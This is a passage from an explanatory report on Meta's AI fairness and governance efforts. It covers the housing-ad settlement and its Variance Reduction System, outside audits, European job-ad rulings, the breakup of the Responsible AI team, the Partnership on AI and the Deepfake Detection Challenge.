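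The team's view matched Candela's approach to India's election, which required a given score to mean the same thing in every language. In the podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Definitions of Fairness*, he said some languages might still get more reviewers than others because they might come under heavier attack.

A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had once blocked a medical-misinformation model because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The staff told researchers not to deploy it until they had removed the disparity between conservatives and liberals. "There's no point, then," the researcher said, because the altered model would have had no effect on the problem. Hao wrote that this happened "countless other times" and cited three newspapers' reports of similar interventions by policy staff. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team said those reports mischaracterized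 individual instances, and declined to comment on the record about retraining the misinformation models.

The policy staff had some reason to look into a disparity. A model might flag more conservative posts because the people who labeled its training data were harsher on conservatives, and "public consensus" is a loose standard for deciding what is false. That would be a reason to check the labels, but not to require equal impact whatever the cause, which protects whichever side posts more falsehoods.

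MIT Technology Review later corrected the article, which had wrongly suggested that Kaplan himself used Fairness Flow. According to the correction, members of his team had asked for misinformation models to be retrained in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. The Responsible AI team wrote its case study after the policy staff had begun their reviews, and many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so in those cases the staff were not defying written guidance. Facebook did not enforce the guidance once it appeared.

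### Housing ads and the Justice Department

Hao told Hickey that a change in Facebook's incentives would "have to come from the outside". Outside pressure has since produced large concessions. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and adopt child-safety measures to end a trial over teen social media addiction, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026). But the best comparison with the Responsible AI team's voluntary work is a case about housing ads.

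The case concerned ad delivery, which is separate from the job recommendations that Facebook tested with Fairness Flow in 2018. An advertiser chooses the audience it is willing to reach, and Meta's software then decides which members of that audience see the ad. It does so through an auction for each opportunity to show an ad, in which every competing ad gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

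The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the model predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad, the ad will win more auctions for women's attention, even if the advertiser wanted to reach both equally.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook's housing ads, charged the company with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's case summary, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find new audiences resembling their existing ones, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta (2023) said VRS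 resulted from more than a year of "collaboration" with the two departments.

VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out the calculation in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all ad views by the target audience on Meta in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's views. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men account for 40% of an ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. When the ratios differ, VRS raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring them closer together.

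The calculation needs data on race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes.

The settlement also set numerical targets, which Facebook had never published for Fairness Flow. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that by the end of that year Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. The consulting firm Guidehouse would check the results, and a federal court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026.

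### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running pairs of ads that were identical except that one was labeled "housing", which turns VRS on. They used ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, because Meta may reject a real housing ad without the label. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 unlabeled ads and below 10% in all 18 labeled ones. The variance for sex was usually small even without VRS.

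Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement imposed no targets. Imana and colleagues therefore gave the hair-product ad, which they expected to reach mostly Black women, each of the three labels in turn:

| Label on the ad | Status of VRS | Black users' share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Required by the settlement | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | Voluntary | 55–60% |
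| None | Off | 60–65% |

The researchers estimated that a balanced result would have been about 42%. The voluntary version of VRS did much less than the compulsory one. This is the most direct comparison available between what Meta did under court supervision and what it did by choice, but it rests on a single non-job ad that the researchers ran three times under each label.

The compulsory version, VRS, also had faults. Across all the pairs, it reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by about 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it.

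The settlement's terms also left gaps. Because they count views instead of people, an ad that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would appear balanced. They also count small and large ads equally. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that if Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the target for race allows, 79% of all views could fall outside the limit.

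The official check was not fully independent either. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. In a compliance report, Guidehouse said it lacked disaggregated data and had created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis.

It is unclear whether Meta has had to meet any targets for housing ads since court oversight ended in June 2026. Brody (2025) wrote in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that the federal government was retreating from civil rights enforcement and that advocates were turning to state laws instead.

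The strongest decision on job ads came from the Netherlands. Global Witness, a nonprofit, had paid Facebook to run real job listings from the website Indeed with gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). The institute also held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, KVIA reported.

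This was close to the technology jobs example Mike Cook had used to criticize Fairness Flow. Under the Dutch decision, accurately predicting who will click is no defense.

In October 2025, the French rights watchdog similarly concluded that Facebook's treatment of job ads was indirect discrimination based on sex. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

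### The break-up

Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023, twenty months after Schroepfer stepped down as CTO. Reuters, citing a report in The Information based on an internal post, said most of its staff would join the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February. The rest would go to the division that builds the company's AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. A spokesperson said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". Jon Carvill, speaking for Meta, added in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that the former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

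Product teams had been free to ignore the central team's advice. Under this arrangement, specialists work alongside the engineers and may have more influence on what they build. But the specialists now belonged to the organization whose products they might need to criticize. Schroepfer had expected product teams to take on more of the work over time, but had still thought a central team necessary.

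It is unclear who has carried out fairness reviews at Meta in 2025 and 2026. Facebook's June 2021 post mentioned other groups that took part in them. Privacy reviewers used fairness as one of their criteria, and the Responsible Innovation and Diversity, Equity & Inclusion teams gathered views from outside experts and underrepresented communities. Meta has since announced the end of its internal diversity program, according to *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, MediaLaws' analysis of the Dutch decision.

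## The Partnership on AI: what founding membership involved

Facebook ran Fairness Flow and the Responsible AI team on its own and could change either at any time. The Partnership on AI gave outsiders half the seats on its board, so it had a better chance of acting as a check on the company. But it could only advise its members, and Facebook decided whether to follow its advice.

### The announcement of September 2016

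Researchers from the founding companies launched the Partnership on September 28, 2016, at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. It grew out of about a year of conversations among the companies' research scientists, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016).

Sources differ on the number of founders. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted the five companies in that title. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, listed six, the same five and DeepMind, the laboratory he had co-founded and Google had bought in 2014. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page also lists six original corporate funders, but it counts Google and DeepMind as one and includes Apple, which was not part of the announcement.

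The founders wanted to "advance public understanding" of AI and to develop best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and reliability. They also made promises about how the new body would work:

- Each of the five companies would have one representative on a ten-member board, and people from universities and nonprofits would fill the other seats.
- The companies would fund it for several years, with a sum they did not disclose.
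- It would publish its research under an open license, along with details of its discussions and meetings.
- It did not intend to lobby governments.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the co-chair, promised a "fiercely independent" organization in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

Yann LeCun, who then reported to Schroepfer, represented Facebook at the launch and on the board. He also gave Facebook's statement, in which he said "we take very seriously the trust people have in us". Parloff thought the project was at least partly meant to defuse public concern about AI.

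The pledge not to lobby covered only the Partnership, so each company remained free to lobby for itself. eWeek reported that the pledge held "for the moment at least". The Partnership later took positions on policy. For example, it urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers and opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial. Such recommendations are not necessarily lobbying, but they go further than educating the public.

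### What a member owes

A company that wants to join applies to the board and, once accepted, makes a charitable contribution every year. The Partnership's governance page mentions no duty to adopt its guidance, no inspection of members' products and no penalty for ignoring a recommendation.

The rules do more to protect the Partnership from its members. Companies and nonprofits must have equal numbers of directors. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide a project's conclusions, so Facebook's director could not rewrite an unwelcome report. Companies' main contributions go to general operations, which stops a donor from funding one project and not another.

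A dissatisfied company could still stop giving money to the Partnership on AI, which got 53% of its revenue from companies in 2025 and the rest from philanthropy. It is also small. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, shows 28 employees and revenue of $9.0 million. The year before, the partnership spent about $1.5 million more than it took in.

The Partnership has kept its promise of openness less well. VentureBeat (2020) reported that it named its members but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. Outsiders therefore usually could not tell whether Facebook had supported a recommendation, opposed it or taken no interest.

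### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Schroepfer mentioned the Partnership on September 5, 2019, when he announced a public contest to build software that detects deepfakes, realistic AI-generated videos of real people doing or saying things that never happened. In the post on Facebook's AI site (Facebook, 2019), he argued that shared datasets had sped up progress in areas such as image recognition and that the industry had no good one for deepfakes.

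He made three commitments. Facebook would spend more than $10 million, which exceeds the Partnership's entire revenue in 2024. It would commission a dataset made with paid, consenting actors and no Facebook user data. The Partnership's new Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity, whose members included Facebook, would oversee the contest.

Schroepfer told reporters that week that deepfakes had not yet caused a serious problem on Facebook, according to Fortune (2019). He said the company was "figuring out in parallel" what its own rules on deepfakes should be, WSLS reported.

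Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) describes how the contest worked. More than 3,500 actors took part in the project, and entrants trained their models on 115,000 videos. Between December 2019 and the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models, and a public leaderboard showed how well each did on a set of test videos. The organizers then ran the models on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen. Some came from the internet, and others had extra distortions, such as face filters or a changed frame rate.

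The best model on the public test scored 82.56%. On the hidden videos the best score was 65.18%, by a different model, which its developer, Selim Seferbekov, had seen finish fourth in public. The other prizewinners had also ranked lower on the public leaderboard:

| Entrant | Hidden rank | Public rank | Log loss, hidden videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 1 | 4 | 0.42798 |
| WM | 2 | 37 | 0.42842 |
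| NtechLab | 3 | 6 | 0.43452 |
| Eighteen years old | 4 | 10 | 0.43476 |
| The Medics | 5 | 17 | 0.43711 |

Facebook called the percentages "accuracy", but the hidden score is probably not the share of videos that the model classified correctly. The contest ranked entries by log loss, which is lower for better models:

log loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*q*)

Here *N* is the number of videos and *q* is the probability the model gave to the right answer for each one. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and *e*^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the reported 65.18%. If Facebook calculated the figure this way, it is the geometric mean of the *q* values, which a single overconfident mistake can lower sharply. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 for nine videos and 0.01 for a tenth would classify 90% of them correctly but score only 57%.

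The headline number may therefore understate how well the detectors worked. But the change in rankings is still good evidence that success on the public test poorly predicted success on unfamiliar fakes, which Facebook called a central unsolved problem.

According to VentureBeat, Schroepfer told reporters, "The winning models were 82% accuracy." Facebook published both figures in its written results and made clear that the winner had scored the less flattering 65.18%. The lower figure is the relevant one for software meant to catch new kinds of deepfake. Schroepfer was more modest about the contest's purpose, telling Engadget that it had taken the industry "from sort of zero to one" and provided some basic baselines. Facebook already had its own detector and planned to use the findings to improve it.

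### What the oversight consisted of

When the Partnership on AI announced the steering committee, it said the members would be "independently overseeing the Challenge", including the scoring. The partnership's *On AI & Media Integrity* later listed nine members: Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and the nonprofits First Draft, XPRIZE and WITNESS. WITNESS is a human rights group that specializes in video.

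According to WITNESS (2020), the committee worked on the scoring and judging criteria, the division of the contest's fund and the terms for sharing entrants' models. It had no input on the dataset, because Facebook and its partners were already building it when the committee formed.

That is a large omission. Schroepfer had blamed unsuitable training data for Facebook's failure to detect the Christchurch video earlier that year, so he knew how much depended on the choice of examples. WITNESS had joined the committee hoping to influence such matters. Its *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* asked for tools that people outside the United States and Europe could use, that could explain their results to a skeptical public, and that worked on the compressed, repeatedly shared videos fact-checkers receive.

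In March 2020, the Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* presented six insights with recommendations. It stressed that journalists and civil-society groups should have access to detection tools, but people making malicious fakes should not. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the report recommended that future contests involve outsiders early enough to affect the design of the dataset, including its treatment of bias, and put some of the prize money toward making tools easier to use. It also suggested that organizers could give trusted groups the code at once and delay its public release by six to twelve months, so that defenders get a head start.

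Another recommendation was that scoring should reflect how rare fakes are. If 10 of 10,000 videos are deepfakes and a detector is right 90% of the time about both real and fake videos, it will catch nine deepfakes and wrongly flag 999 real videos. This problem is easy to miss in a contest whose test set contains a much larger share of fakes.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss most misleading video. The Partnership's report gave the example of a 2019 clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. WITNESS cited a survey of fact-checks from the early coronavirus pandemic in which 59% of the videos were real footage that people had edited or presented in a false context.

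Facebook delivered the dataset, and the winners received $1 million in prizes. The committee gave substantive advice on the rules, but its oversight was not fully independent, because Facebook had a seat on it and had decided on the data without the committee. Its authority was also limited to the contest. It had no say over how Facebook treated deepfakes on its own platform, where a decision would have had greater consequences for the company.

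### Access Now resigns

When Access Now, an international digital rights organization, joined the Partnership in 2019, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments had to match them with binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped to influence companies' behavior, but did not find that the Partnership had changed members' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to seeking agreement among groups with "radically differing views". Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting either.

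The complaint about civil society's role arose even though nonprofit, civic and human rights groups made up more than half of the Partnership's 100-plus members. Their majority counted for little because the organization sought consensus. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, sold the technology and could keep selling it if the members failed to agree.

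Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organization had been running programs for only two years. She said there was already evidence of "incremental choices" by companies, and noted that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the deepfake contest. She also pointed to work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and had tried to inform the debate without taking a side.

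Her request for patience was reasonable, but the contest is weak evidence that Facebook had changed. The company paid for it, chose the data and gained research it could use. The Partnership may have helped bring the contest about, since Facebook and WITNESS had co-chaired its expert group on AI and the media for a year before it. But the contest did not require Facebook to give up anything it wanted to do, which was the kind of change Access Now's complaint was about.

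### The charge of forestalling regulation

Some critics think such bodies do harm by making laws seem unnecessary. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in a 2019 essay for The Intercept that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and counted the Partnership as part of that effort. Hao later made a similar argument about Facebook's work on bias.

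The Partnership's choice of targets gives the charge some support. In 2020 it published a paper opposing PATTERN, an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons used to help decide which prisoners to release early. It took no comparable stand on facial recognition, which its members sold. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies, though it had started an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits.

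The best defense of the Partnership on AI's voluntary guidance is that governments can use it when they write regulation. According to its *Progress Through Partnership* timeline, the White House cited the Partnership's work on documenting machine-learning systems in the 2022 AI Bill of Rights, several federal agencies cited its policy work in 2024, and in 2025 it helped draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Groups campaigning for bans also continued to do so while they were members.

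This is a fair defense of the Partnership but a weaker defense of Facebook. The AI Bill of Rights was not binding, and companies could choose whether to sign the European code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, by then its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Helping to pay for an organization that contributes to regulation clearly did not commit Meta to accepting the result. Ochigame's claim about motives is hard to prove, and Europe passed laws anyway.

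### Where Meta used the guidance

The Partnership's timeline lists two occasions when Meta used the Partnership's work. When Meta released the 175-billion-parameter language model OPT-175B in 2022, it cited the Partnership's publication norms, which are guidance on releasing AI research responsibly. In 2024 Meta was among 16 organizations that published case studies on how they had adopted the Partnership's framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI.

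These cases suggest that Meta did not ignore the Partnership altogether. The guidance reached people who were releasing a major model, and the case study put an account of the company's practice on the public record. But in the timeline, Meta only "cites" the publication norms, while Google DeepMind "adopts" the Partnership's recommendations on the treatment of data workers in the same year. A citation does not establish that Meta would have released the model differently without the norms. The case studies were the organizations' own reports, so they are better evidence of what Meta said it did than of how well that worked.

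### Membership in 2025 and 2026

Meta remained a member after it broke up the Responsible AI team. The Partnership on AI lists it as a partner in its annual report for 2025, and still listed it on its *Organization* page in early 2026. The membership rules require partners to make an annual contribution, but the report gives no amount for Meta.

The company's place on the board is less certain. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the Responsible AI team, held Facebook's seat around 2021, according to the Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) made Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, one of its two vice chairs. According to Fortune (2025), Pineau announced in April 2025 that she would leave Meta at the end of May.

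Three directors left the board that August and three joined. The Partnership on AI replaced its directors from DeepMind and IBM with others from the same companies, but did not mention Meta in its announcement. It said the board's new leaders in 2026 came from the BBC, Capital One and a nonprofit. Meta therefore no longer held the vice chair position, and it is unclear whether anyone from the company still has a seat.

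For its tenth anniversary in 2026, the Partnership announced plans to collect "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". It will invite organizations, starting with its own members, to report their actions, progress and outcomes on a public Global AI Progress Hub. A working group that includes people from outside the membership will guide an annual report on whether those actions are producing results. This would address part of Access Now's complaint, since outsiders could compare what a company promised with what it did. But organizations will choose what to submit, and the plan includes no penalty for a member that submits nothing.
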